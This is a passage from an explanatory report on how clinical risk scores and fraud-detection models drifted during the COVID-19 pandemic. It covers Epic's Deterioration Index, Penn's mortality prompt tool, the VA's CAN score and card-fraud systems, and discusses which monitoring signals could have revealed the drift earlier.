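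Stanford was more cautious, telling KFF Health News that it was not using AI to manage hospitalised COVID-19 patients, partly because the expected surge had not come and there were too few patients to test a model on. In July, *How A.I. is helping doctors triage patients in urgent care* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Stanford would introduce an experimental triage system built on Epic's algorithm within a month or so.

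### The test at Michigan

Michigan had calculated the index for every inpatient since late 2018 without showing it to clinicians. This made the hospital a good place to test it, because nobody could have prevented a deterioration by acting on the score.

A first version of the Michigan study appeared in April 2020. It covered 174 COVID-19 patients admitted to ordinary wards between 9 March and 7 April, of whom 61 (35%) later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The score's AUC was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.84). The score was systematically too high when read as a probability.

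Label delay affected even this fairly quick outcome. The researchers had to exclude 78 patients who had not deteriorated but were still in hospital, because their final outcomes were not yet known. Depending on those outcomes, the true share of patients who deteriorated could have been anywhere from 24% to 55%.

The journal version by Singh and colleagues followed admissions until 20 May and had to exclude only 27 such patients. Of 392 hospitalisations, 103 (26%) ended in deterioration, and the AUC was 0.79. The researchers chose 68.8 as the threshold for high risk. Among patients who reached it, 74% deteriorated, but these made up only 39% of all the patients who did. They published percentages, which correspond to about these counts:

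| Highest score | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68.8 or above | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Below 68.8 | 63 | 275 | 338 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

Of the 54 patients flagged by the score, 40 deteriorated, a positive predictive value of 74%. The sensitivity was 39%, because 103 patients deteriorated in total. A high threshold selects the most obvious cases, so most alerts are right, but it selects too few patients to cover everyone who will deteriorate. Here, 54 alerts could have caught at most 52% of the 103. Of the 338 patients below the threshold, 63 (19%) deteriorated, so a low score was also poor reassurance. Singh and colleagues found no threshold at which both sensitivity and positive predictive value were high.

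The 74% was also high in large part because these patients were so sick. If the index had the same sensitivity and false alert rate on a ward where 4% of patients deteriorate, only about one alert in four would be correct.

The warning usually came early enough to be useful. Of the patients correctly flagged by the index, half crossed the threshold at least 24 hours before they deteriorated, but a quarter crossed it 1.4 hours or less before.

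### An error in the low-risk figure

Hospitals also hoped to use the index to find patients who could safely move to a field hospital. The Michigan researchers tested this on patients who had spent at least 48 hours in hospital without deteriorating. According to the journal abstract, 14 of these 286 patients (13%) had never exceeded a score of 37.9, and 90% of this low-risk group stayed well.

These numbers are inconsistent, because 14 is only 5% of 286. The April version had 14 low-risk patients out of 109, or 13%, so the 14 was probably left over from that version. The full text repeats the 14 and gives 65 as the number of patients excluded from this analysis, which matches the April data (174 minus 109) but not the later data (392 minus 286 is 106).

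The other results in the full text are enough to estimate the right number. Of the 286 patients, 55 later deteriorated. A sensitivity of 91% means 50 of them had scored above 37.9 and 5 had not. If those 5 were 10% of the low-risk group, the group had about 50 patients, or 17% of the 286.

The corrected group is more than three times as large as the abstract implies, but no safer. One in ten of its patients deteriorated, compared with one in five of all 286. The AUC for this use was only 0.65, and Singh and colleagues advised against reducing care based on the index alone.

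### Did the new disease make the index worse?

An AUC of 0.79 on COVID-19 patients shows a decline only if the index did better on other patients. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups at Michigan. The index had an AUC of 0.803 for 21,740 hospital stays in 2019 and 0.802 for 607 stays by COVID-19 patients in 2020, even though the share who deteriorated had risen from 4% to 21%. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.76 to 0.85, which allows for a small decline but rules out a collapse. Cummings and colleagues were testing their own rival model, so they had no reason to favor Epic's.

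This is probably because the index depends mostly on signs of severity. Fever can point to different diseases, but low oxygen and fast breathing are dangerous whatever causes them. The main change was in the case mix.

The scores were never reliable as percentages, so their poor calibration is not evidence that the virus damaged the model either. If the index had been accurate before, a fivefold rise in deterioration would have made its probabilities too low, but they were too high. Byrd and colleagues also found them too high among general inpatients in 2021, and they consider poor calibration unsurprising in an ordinal model.

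A model designed for these patients could do better than Epic's index. *Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19* (Kamran, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes one built from nine variables, including breathing rate, oxygen flow and whether the patient was standing, sitting or lying during blood pressure measurement. On 956 COVID-19 admissions at Michigan, it had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the index. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1 percentage point for the new model and 31 for the index. At 12 other medical centres, combined into seven groups, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.84.

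The researchers trained this model, too, only on patients admitted before the pandemic, using 35,040 admissions of people with breathing difficulties from 2015 to 2019. They used COVID-19 patients only to help choose the variables. Old data could therefore work for a new disease if the old patients resembled the new ones. However, the comparison favours the new model because its developers trained it for exactly the outcome they tested.

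The index also measures oxygen use crudely, registering whether a patient receives extra oxygen but not how much. That input stays the same even if a patient's oxygen flow triples in a day. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* (2023), a study at Kaiser Permanente in California, points out this limitation and reports that adding five predictors, including the flow rate and its recent change, raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.83.

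The published AUCs for Epic's index vary widely, even among COVID-19 patients at one hospital:

| Study | Patients | Deterioration means | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cummings and colleagues | Michigan, 2019 | Intensive care, ventilator, cardiac arrest or death | 0.80 |
| Cummings and colleagues | Michigan, COVID-19 | Intensive care, ventilator or death | 0.80 |
| Singh and colleagues | Michigan, COVID-19 | Intensive care, ventilator or death | 0.79 |
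| Kamran and colleagues (2022) | Michigan, COVID-19, on oxygen | High-flow oxygen, ventilator, blood pressure drugs or death within five days | 0.66 |
| *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* | California, COVID-19 | Intensive breathing support, intensive care or death within 72 hours | 0.70 |
| Byrd and colleagues | Eight Midwestern hospitals, 2021, all diseases | Intensive care, ventilator or death | 0.69 |

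The choice of patients, the outcome and the method of counting all seem to affect the AUC more than the virus did. Byrd and colleagues obtained 0.69 when they used the highest score from each stay, and 0.76 when they checked whether the patient deteriorated in the 12 hours after each score. Epic switched between these methods in late 2022, and the average AUC it reports fell from 0.801 to 0.710. A hospital that compared its COVID-19 results with a published figure based on another method could easily have inferred a decline that had not happened, or missed a real one.

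### A score that nurses can add up by hand

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) was an obvious alternative. It gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and adds two points if the patient is receiving oxygen. A total of 7 or more indicates high risk. NEWS2 is the updated version.

*Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology* followed 1,288 hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the West of England. Half had a first NEWS2 score of only 0 to 2, although 26% of the whole group died during that hospital stay. The score's AUC was 0.77 for death within two days and 0.65 for death within 30 days. *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19*, which used data from Britain, Norway and Wuhan, also found that NEWS2 with age added was moderately good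 at predicting intensive care or death within three days and worse at 14 days.

Later readings were more informative than the first one. In the West of England, 66% of patients whose score reached 7 at some point died or needed intensive care, against 11% or fewer of those who stayed below 7. This result is not comparable with the apparently much weaker Michigan result for Epic's index. A patient's highest score can come in the last hours of life, too late to be a warning, whereas Singh and colleagues counted only scores from before the deterioration.

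Direct comparisons on the same patients give mixed results. Among Michigan's COVID-19 patients, Cummings and colleagues found that the index performed better than NEWS. The AUCs were 0.80 and 0.77 when each stay counted once, a borderline difference, and 0.80 and 0.75 when every score counted separately, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, found the reverse in 362,926 stays of all kinds at seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses between 2019 and 2023, with AUCs of 0.83 for NEWS and 0.81 for the index. At thresholds that caught about half of the deteriorations, 9.5% of high NEWS scores correctly predicted deterioration, compared with 6.3% of high index scores. The study's affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind a competing model that ranked first in the comparison,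 which is a reason for some caution. Only the Michigan comparison was limited to COVID-19 patients, so for the new disease the evidence favours the index over NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, though by a modest margin at a single hospital.

### The index since 2020

Hospitals still use the index, but the evidence for it is mixed. Byrd and colleagues reviewed 50 deteriorations by hand and found none that was clearly preventable, mostly because staff already knew the patients were critically ill. Edelson and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from Stanford, where patients who crossed the alert threshold of 65 appeared less likely to need an escalation of care than those who did not. Since a higher score should mean a higher risk, this suggests the alerts prompted useful care. Kaiser Permanente has built its extended COVID-19 version into its records system.

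As of October 2024, Epic had still not published its development study in a peer-reviewed journal. The FDA considers such early warning software a medical device, but according to Edelson and colleagues it had cleared only two general early warning scores, neither of them Epic's.

### Was this a failure, and who could have known?

The index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as it had ranked others, and most of its strongest warnings at Michigan were right. Its low sensitivity was a serious limitation for an early warning system, but nothing indicates that COVID-19 caused it. Despite these later results, the decision to rely on the index is harder to defend, because in April 2020 it was untested on COVID-19 patients and hospitals could not know how well it would rank them. It is unknown whether relying on the index left patients better or worse off.

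The same-day signals would have helped little. A drift detector comparing the new patients with those of 2019 would have correctly flagged an enormous change in case mix, even though the AUC stayed the same. The number of high scores would also have risen because more patients were very ill.

Measured error was more useful here than for most models because the outcomes came quickly and were obvious. Half of the Michigan patients who deteriorated did so within 2.5 days of admission. A hospital could have checked, for each COVID-19 patient moved to intensive care, whether the score had crossed the threshold beforehand. This check requires no baseline for the new disease, and it finds misses that nobody complains about. In the first month at Michigan, it would have found about 37 misses and 24 catches.

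Those 61 cases limited what one hospital could learn by early April. The interval for sensitivity ran from about 27% to 52%, which was low enough to conclude that the index should not be the only safeguard. The AUC interval of 0.68 to 0.84 ruled out a useless score but not a substantial decline from 0.80. Small numbers also made the newer model's results uncertain. In summer 2020 its AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.57 in one group of patients and from 0.77 to 0.58 in another, but neither drop was statistically significant.

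Hospitals could have compared the index's performance on COVID-19 patients with its performance on their 2019 patients, if they had stored the scores, and with NEWS calculated on the same COVID-19 patients. They could also have pooled their results. Even if only one in ten of the 16,000 patients in Epic's May announcement had deteriorated, the combined data would have been enough to estimate the index's sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points.

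## Risk scores that missed patients without raising an alarm

Nurses at Michigan noticed within weeks when the share of patients triggering sepsis alerts doubled. Staff had no such warning from two other American risk scores. One is used at the University of Pennsylvania Health System (Penn Medicine) to flag cancer patients who may die within six months, and it flagged fewer of them in 2020. The other ranks more than five million military veterans by their risk of hospitalisation or death. Several programmes act on the top tenth of that ranking, a group that stays the same size even when the veterans' health changes.

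### Prompts to talk about the end of life

When a cancer patient dies, the medical record usually contains no conversation about what the patient wanted from treatment and at the end of life. Penn's Conversation Connect tool is meant to prompt these conversations earlier. Every Thursday it estimates the probability of death within 180 days for each patient with an upcoming oncology appointment. Since January 2019, it has prompted clinicians to consider having the conversation when the estimate is 10% or more. A missed prompt has no immediate visible effect, but it can leave a patient on chemotherapy they would have declined if asked.

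*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments at 18 Penn clinics in 2019 and 2020. It treats March to May 2020 as a transition and compares the months before with the months after.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | 141,969 | 67,785 |
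| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Appointments flagged | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity, first appointment | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity, random appointment | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Appointments with no earlier laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Remote appointments | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Observed deaths within six months | 7.4% | 6.4% |

At patients' first appointments in the earlier period, the tool flagged 59 of every 100 who went on to die. At first appointments in the second half of 2020, it flagged 42 of every 100. The patients' age, race, insurance and recorded illnesses barely changed between the periods.

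The way the researchers chose patients may exaggerate this fall. According to their detailed methods, they calculated sensitivity only for patients who appeared in just one of the two periods. Patients who appeared only in the later period had not visited these clinics between January 2019 and February 2020, so most were probably new and had short records. The earlier group also included long-standing patients whose first appointment in the data came after months of test results. New patients have shorter records in any year. Choosing a random appointment should reduce this problem, because patients will usually have had some tests by then. On that measure, sensitivity fell by 12 points instead of 17.

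### Why a patient without tests looks healthy

The model uses gradient-boosted trees, as does the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Parikh, Manz and colleagues built it using data from patients seen in 2016 (*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, 2019). Its 559 inputs cover demographics, diagnosis codes and laboratory results from the previous 180 days. The most important input is the latest level of albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness.

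A model of this kind needs a value for every input, even if nobody ran the test. The developers entered zero for a missing count and the median of all patients for a missing measurement. Only 4% of the patients died within six months, so the median is close to the typical value for a survivor. Survivors' latest albumin averaged 4.0 grams per decilitre, compared with 3.7 for those who died. A patient with no blood tests therefore gets an ordinary albumin level and a count of zero results.

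Treating a missing test as a sign of good health works well in normal times, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Before the pandemic, untested patients had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 16% for tested patients.

In 2020 there were other reasons for a missing test. Parikh and colleagues suggest that stay-at-home orders and fear of infection kept patients away. To check that the clinics were not just seeing healthier people, they fitted a second model to the pre-pandemic data to predict, from a patient's demographics and illnesses, whether there would be tests on file. It predicted tests for 81.2% of the later appointments, but only 75.9% had them, a gap of about 3,600 appointments in seven months.

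The share of appointments in the group without tests grew by more than a third, but the group's average score stayed at 1.5%. The middle half of its scores fell between 1.2% and 1.4%. Scores this low are very confident predictions, so confidence-based routing would have sent almost none of them to a reviewer.

Some of these patients may have been in danger. *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives*, which two of the study's researchers wrote for New America in 2022, argues that sicker people often avoided the hospital and left less data behind, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. If so, the label relationship would have changed, because an empty laboratory record would imply a higher risk than before. The best test would be the death rate among untested patients before and during the pandemic, but the preprint doesn't report it. If the rate stayed near 1.5%,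 the model was right about these patients and its problem was elsewhere.

### How much the missing tests explain

The average score is a mixture of the scores for tested and untested appointments. In the later period the two groups averaged 14.0% and 1.5%. If those averages are held fixed and only the shares change, the mixture is:

Before: 0.177 × 1.5% + 0.823 × 14.0% = 11.8%

After: 0.241 × 1.5% + 0.759 × 14.0% = 11.0%

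The extra untested appointments lower the average by 0.8 points, about a third of the observed 2.2-point fall. If we use the pre-pandemic average of 16% for tested patients, the effect is 0.9 points, or about two-fifths of the fall.

A similar calculation estimates how much missing tests reduced the prompts. Suppose the tool never flags an untested patient, which must be nearly true because those patients' scores are so close to 1.5%. Before the pandemic, the tool flagged 35.0% of appointments, and 82.3% of appointments had tests, so it would have flagged 42.5% of those with tests. At that same rate, it would have flagged 32.3% of all appointments in the later period. Missing tests would then account for 2.7 of the 6.8 percentage points by which the flagged share fell.

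Most of the decline therefore came from patients who had tests, whose average score fell from 16% to 14%. Part of this drop may have been accurate, because the death rate fell too. But patients counted as tested if they had at least one result on file. A patient who had one blood test but would normally have had five has fewer chances to show an abnormal value, and fewer visits also produce fewer diagnosis codes, another important input. The published figures don't show how much of the drop came from healthier patients and how much from less complete records.

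The move to remote appointments had little direct effect on the average risk score. In the later period, scores averaged 10.3% for patients seen remotely and 11.2% for those seen in person. With a quarter of appointments remote, this difference lowers the overall average by about 0.2 points. The direction of the difference is also uncertain, because a figure caption in the same preprint reports a slightly higher score for the remote patients.

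The 180-day window also delayed the effect. A patient who had a blood test in early March 2020 and then stayed away still counted as tested until early September. Consistent with this delay, the share of untested appointments rose gradually, from 17.7% before the pandemic to 19.8% between March and May and 24.1% afterwards. A weekly count of tests ordered would probably have dropped well before the model's inputs changed much.

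### How calibration and ranking could hold up

Parikh, Zhang and colleagues later published a journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022). It reports a substantial and sustained decline in the identification of high-risk patients, although calibration and overall discrimination "did not markedly decline". Both can be true because, as in the ovarian cancer example, lower scores can reduce the number of alerts a model raises without changing its AUC.

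If every patient's score falls by a sixth, as the average did, a patient who would have scored 11.5% now scores 9.6%, and the doctor gets no prompt. Lower scores remove both true and false alerts. The tool appears to have wrongly flagged about 32% of survivors before the pandemic and 26% afterwards, an estimate that combines sensitivities for random appointments with death rates and flagged shares for all appointments. If scores follow a bell curve among both survivors and patients who died, these estimates imply that the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.74. The absolute AUC values are unreliable, since the figures cover different sets of patients and an earlier validation at Penn found 0.89. But the calculation shows that sensitivity can fall sharply with only a small loss in the tool's ability to rank patients by risk.

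Average calibration hardly changed either. Before the pandemic, the average predicted risk was 1.8 times the observed death rate (13.2% against 7.4%). Afterwards it was 1.7 times (11.0% against 6.4%). This comparison assumes that both numbers count appointments. The researchers also warn that they may have missed some later deaths. On these figures, the model predicted too many deaths in both periods, so lower scores brought its average slightly closer to the observed death rate, even though more of the patients who died had scores below 10%.

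The stable AUC also suggests that the untested patients' true risk did not rise sharply. If it had risen to 5%, to take an invented figure, nearly a fifth of all deaths would have been in the group with the lowest scores, and the AUC would have dropped by roughly 0.1. The journal version would almost certainly have shown a drop that large. More of the missed patients probably had tests and scored a little under 10%.

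Lowering the threshold to about 8% would have restored many of the lost prompts, but it would still have missed patients scored at 1.5%. A threshold low enough to include them would have flagged most people in the clinic. To reach these patients, someone would have had to list everyone with overdue tests and call them.

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a single-hospital study of deaths after surgery, similarly found that the AUC of its gradient-boosted models was almost unaffected, while the trade-off between sensitivity and positive predictive value became drastically worse.

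### Who noticed at Penn

The flagged share was the best same-week signal. Parikh and colleagues report its monthly trend within each period, which gives estimates of about 33% in February 2020, 26% in June and 31% in December. With roughly 10,000 appointments a month, chance would move the share by about half a point, so a control chart would probably have signalled a change by June. But the share might also have fallen because the patients who still came were healthier. To see that the records had changed, an analyst would also have needed the share of patients without tests.

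None of the published accounts mentions a doctor who noticed the missing prompts. The clinicians' review during development would not have caught the problem either, because it covered only flagged patients. In that review, in October 2018, doctors at one practice judged 100 of 171 flagged patients suitable for the conversation.

KFF Health News' January 2025 article *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* says the problem was discovered in a "routine tech checkup" but doesn't say when. The 180-day outcomes for the last patients in the study were not complete until mid-2021, and the preprint appeared in March 2022, almost two years after the first lockdowns. The article says the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. That number seems to be the fall in the flagged share, which measures how many prompts doctors received, not how accurate the prompts were.

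Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with patients who needed one. This is plausible. If 6.4% of the 21,961 patients seen in the later period died within six months, about 1,400 died, and a fall in sensitivity of 12 to 17 points would mean 160 to 230 additional misses. The total was larger because the tool already missed 41% of dying patients at their first appointment before the pandemic.

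The scores began to return to normal toward the end of 2020, presumably as routine care resumed. KFF Health News reported that Penn was still using the tool.

### A list that is always the same length

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to estimate the chance that a primary care patient will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The VA trained version 2.5, a logistic regression, on data from 2016 and deployed it in January 2019. The software calculates a probability for each patient every week and converts it into a percentile rank from 0 to 99. Several VA programmes treat a rank of 90 or above as high risk.

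In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the original formula to 7.2 million veterans. They used scores from each December between 2016 and 2020 and measured the 90-day outcomes the following March. The last three columns below are calculated from their yearly percentages of true and false positives, so their values can differ from the published ones by 0.1 points.

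| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Observed outcomes | Flagged | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 9.99% | 18.2% | 48.4% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 10.00% | 18.7% | 48.2% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 9.99% | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 9.99% | 15.7% | 50.2% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 9.99% | 14.2% | 47.8% |

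The flagged share is constant by design. If every veteran became twice as ill, the list would stay the same length and the alert rate wouldn't change. A rank threshold does protect against one failure that affected Penn. If all scores fall together, the same people keep their flags. But it gives no protection when only some patients lose their test results, because those who stayed at home then rank below those who still came in.

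The average predicted risk also gave little warning, staying between 3.7% and 3.9% while the outcome became about a quarter rarer. The raw probability needed to reach rank 90 might have been a more sensitive signal, because it can change even though the number of people above that rank is fixed. In December 2020 there seem to have been fewer very high scores, since the average fell while the median rose slightly.

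### Fewer true alerts because of fewer hospital stays

Kolla and colleagues report that positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the first and last year, which they estimate meant 18,288 additional false positives. They attribute the decline to a rarer outcome and shifted inputs. The yearly figures make it possible to test how much of the decline the rarer outcome alone would explain.

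With a list of fixed length, the positive predictive value is:

sensitivity × outcome rate / share flagged

For December 2018, this is 47.3% × 3.89% / 9.99% = 18.4%. Changing only the outcome rate to 2.97%, its value in the last year, gives 47.3% × 2.97% / 9.99% = 14.1%. The observed value was 14.2%, so the lower outcome rate is enough to explain the whole fall.

Holding sensitivity fixed is a simplification. When fewer people have the outcome, fewer have very high scores, so the cut-off for the top tenth drops slightly to fill the list. If veterans with and without the outcome each keep their 2018 distribution of scores, and both distributions are bell curves, the predicted value is 14.3%, which leads to the same conclusion. Even with a perfect ranking, the figure would have fallen from at most 38.9% to at most 29.7%, because there were fewer outcomes to find for the same number of places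 on the list.

Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 inputs, mostly after 2019, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays, albumin, blood pressure and pulse. Retraining the model without these inputs, both all at once and by type, did not reduce the drift on any measure. This would be expected if the main cause was a lower outcome rate, because no choice of inputs could then have removed the drift.

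The shifts may still have done some harm. By the published figures, sensitivity fell from 50.2% to 48.0% in the last year, which would mean about 3,500 fewer high-risk veterans identified, although the confidence interval includes no change. Some vital signs have the same weakness as Penn's laboratory tests, because the formula puts an unknown pulse in the same category as one between 60 and 90 beats a minute and treats unknown blood pressure and breathing rate similarly. A veteran who switched to telephone appointments could therefore be scored as having a normal pulse without anyone measuring it. Harm to some patients and gains for others could cancel out in the totals.

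*Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* describes a comparable case among 2,892 patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The performance of a previously validated model declined only modestly, except in its positive predictive value. The paper gives as the likely reason that deaths and ventilator use had become much less common.

### A fall that began before lockdown

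Positive predictive value fell by 4.2 points after December 2018. The largest drop, 2.7 points, came between the lists of December 2018 and December 2019. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 to measure gradual drift, and 2019 with 2020 to measure the effect of the pandemic, so only their comparison of the whole period includes that drop.

The outcome rate over the 90 days was a fifth lower than a year earlier, but most of that drop cannot be due to lockdown. The researchers used the last scores of each year, so the 90 days for the 2019 list probably ran from the last week of December to the last week of March 2020. Only 14 to 20 of those days fell on or after 11 March, when the pandemic was declared. For the pandemic to explain the whole drop, hospital admissions and deaths would have had to almost stop on those days. If they had halved, that would explain roughly half of the drop.

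The rest must have another cause, which the study doesn't identify. Kolla and colleagues list improved data quality, new diagnostic criteria and changes in case mix as general reasons why an outcome rate can move. A change in how the VA recorded hospital stays, for instance, could have produced a sudden step, but this is a guess. Because the study uses a single score per year, it also can't show in which month the decline began.

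The outcome became harder to interpret during the pandemic. A veteran with chest pain who would have gone to hospital in 2019 might have stayed at home in 2020. If he survived, his high-risk flag counts as a false positive in the study, even though he was as ill as the model predicted. The lower positive predictive value therefore reflects a change in how people used hospitals as well as any change in their health.

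### A quality measure that looked steady

The VA also uses the high-risk list to judge its own care. One measure is the share of high-risk veterans who receive a visit for palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and support people with serious illness. That share was 2.9% for the 2018 list, 2.6% for 2019 and 2.8% for 2020, so a manager would have seen little reason for concern.

The patients counted in the stable percentage had changed. Among high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the share who neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Hospital admission or death had become rarer overall, which would by itself have raised the share to about 68% if the odds for these veterans fell by the same proportion as everyone else's. Parikh, who also worked on this study, warned in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that such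 a stable figure could mislead policymakers, and recommended pausing measures of this kind during a major disruption. He also acknowledged that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so these visits were not necessarily wasted.

### Who noticed at the VA

Neither the study nor the interview mentions anyone at the VA who raised the problem at the time. Kolla and colleagues analysed the data between January 2023 and December 2024 and published in August 2025, more than five years after the first drop. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Parikh said that clinicians had experienced the underlying changes firsthand, including fewer laboratory tests and less severely ill patients staying at home. Clinicians could see these changes without knowing how they would affect a national ranking. Parikh thought that tracking missing tests and telehealth use might have given an early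 warning.

Checking outcomes would have caught the failure sooner. Outcomes for this score are known after 90 days, so the VA could have evaluated the December 2019 list in spring 2020, apart from any lag in its records. The positive predictive value had been between 18.2% and 18.7% for three years, and it fell to 15.7% for this list. With more than 500,000 people on the list, chance could not explain the drop. Comparing predicted and observed outcomes (3.9% against 3.1%) would have shown the same break and pointed to the outcome rate as the first thing to investigate.

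Correcting the probabilities would not have changed the list of veterans in the top tenth because, as Kolla and colleagues point out, standard recalibration preserves the order of the scores. The VA could have shortened the list or accepted a lower hit rate until hospital use recovered. Kolla and colleagues note that a newer version, CAN 3.0, may behave differently, but they did not test it. Their data end in March 2021, so they do not show whether the older version's performance recovered.

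Regular checks of this kind take staff time. Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms. At Stanford, an audit of two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

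## Fraud detection on payment cards and unemployment claims

When a bank wrongly declines a payment, the customer finds out at once, unlike the patients at Penn whose doctors received no prompt. Card companies say they caught the problem in 2020 before many customers noticed it. California's unemployment agency did much worse. At the end of 2020, a fraud screen led it to stop paying 1.4 million claims, and hundreds of thousands of honest claimants had to prove their identity before payments resumed.

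### How a card payment gets its score

A card-fraud model compares each payment with past behaviour. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes the model at American Express (Amex), which consists of more than 1,000 decision trees. Each tree is a branching set of questions, such as whether the customer has visited this shop in the last six months and whether the amount is comparatively high. Together the trees produce a probability of fraud. The payment goes through unless this probability is above a threshold, in which case Amex declines it and texts the customer to ask whether the purchase is genuine.

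Mastercard lets each bank choose the score at which it sends an alert or rejects a payment. Some banks send suspicious payments to an analyst, who can check the customer's history or phone the customer. In Fortune's *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* (2020), Rehak, whose start-up makes fraud-detection software, called human review essential when a false alarm has serious consequences, such as blocking an important payment by a valued customer.

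### What lockdown did to the scores

In March 2020, honest customers began to shop in ways that had previously suggested card theft. They went from store to store looking for supplies, including to supermarkets they had never used. People who used to shop in person bought items such as pyjamas and prescriptions online, and many spent large sums at once.

As in the invented sepsis example, the same inputs now implied a different risk. If honest online payments double and the number of fraudulent ones stays the same, an online payment is about half as likely to be fraudulent as before, but the model's score for it doesn't change.

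However, fraud may well have increased too. The trade press article *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reported that banks were seeing a sharp rise in fraud while their detection systems struggled with the new patterns. A bank whose alerts doubled therefore couldn't assume the extra ones were false.

### What the companies reported

David Excell, founder of Featurespace, a company that uses AI to detect card fraud, told MIT Technology Review in May 2020 that the pandemic had not affected its models too badly (Heaven, 2020, *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*). Expensive purchases and spending in new places raise suspicion, and customers were doing less of both. Excell called the change "a contraction of their old habits". Featurespace's engineers had to adjust only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, which are mid-priced and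 unusual enough for a model to flag. Feedzai, another fraud-detection company, said its models had also held up, partly because they rely on each customer's own behaviour instead of that of broad groups.

Amex had used gradient-boosted trees to detect fraud since 2014 and planned to finish introducing a new version, Gen X, by March 2020. According to New America, tests before the launch showed that spending patterns under lockdown would have triggered far too many alerts. Amex postponed the launch and kept the old model running, and staff wrote manual overrides for types of transaction that a pre-pandemic model would probably flag.

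Amex spent most of 2020 repairing its Gen X model, which the pandemic had made outdated. The team needed to test it on many new scenarios, but Amex's cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, seemed short of capacity because so much of the world had moved online. Amazon declined to give Tech Brew usage figures. Testing one idea took up to a month, and staff worked weekends, when there was less competition for servers. Amex introduced Gen X to 10% of cardholders in mid-November 2020 and to all 112 million cards in January 2021.

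The most detailed account comes from FICO. Its software, which 9,000 financial institutions use to detect fraud on 2 billion cards, scores each transaction from 1 to 999, with higher scores for likelier fraud. In *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, Dave (2022) reported for Reuters that the surge in online shopping raised scores because online payments had historically been fraudulent more often. Without intervention, the software would have led banks to deny millions of legitimate purchases.

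FICO said automatic alarms alerted its 20 monitoring analysts to the unusual buying. Habits were changing too fast to rebuild the model, so the company advised US banks to raise the score above which they reviewed and rejected transactions from 850 to 900. This spared banks from reviewing 67% of the legitimate transactions above the old threshold. FICO said consumers faced few denials. An alarm on the data apparently came first here, unlike at Michigan, where nurses' complaints had led the hospital to act.

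FICO didn't report how much fraud scored between 850 and 900, which banks gave up catching when they raised the threshold. It said that in the first six months of the pandemic, its clients detected 25% more of total US fraud than expected, and 60% more in the UK. Those gains might have come from the new threshold, from analysts having more time for the worst cases, or from an increase in easily detected fraud. Dave's article also doesn't give the date of the alarms or how soon the advice followed.

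Featurespace and Amex seem to disagree about whether people were shopping in new places, but both may be right. Amex staff described the first rush for supplies, while Featurespace's Excell spoke weeks later, when many customers had settled into buying less. The companies also serve different customers. A fraud model's alert rate could therefore rise at one bank and fall at another during the same lockdown.

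All of these are companies' statements about their own products. Featurespace, Amex and FICO did not tell reporters what share of fraud their models missed in spring 2020, or how many honest payments banks declined, so readers cannot calculate the models' sensitivity or positive predictive value. A Bank of England survey cited by New America is more independent but not specific to fraud. More than a third of banks in that survey said their predictive models had become less accurate.

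### Two kinds of error with different delays

A bank learns of missed fraud when the cardholder notices a charge and disputes it. That may be weeks later, when the monthly statement arrives. Until then, the bank's records list the charge as an ordinary payment.

A wrongly declined payment never produces a dispute, because no money has moved. The bank learns of the mistake within minutes if the customer answers the bank's fraud alert text, and perhaps within hours if the customer phones to complain. If the customer pays with another card instead, the bank may never learn of the mistake and might count the decline as prevented fraud.

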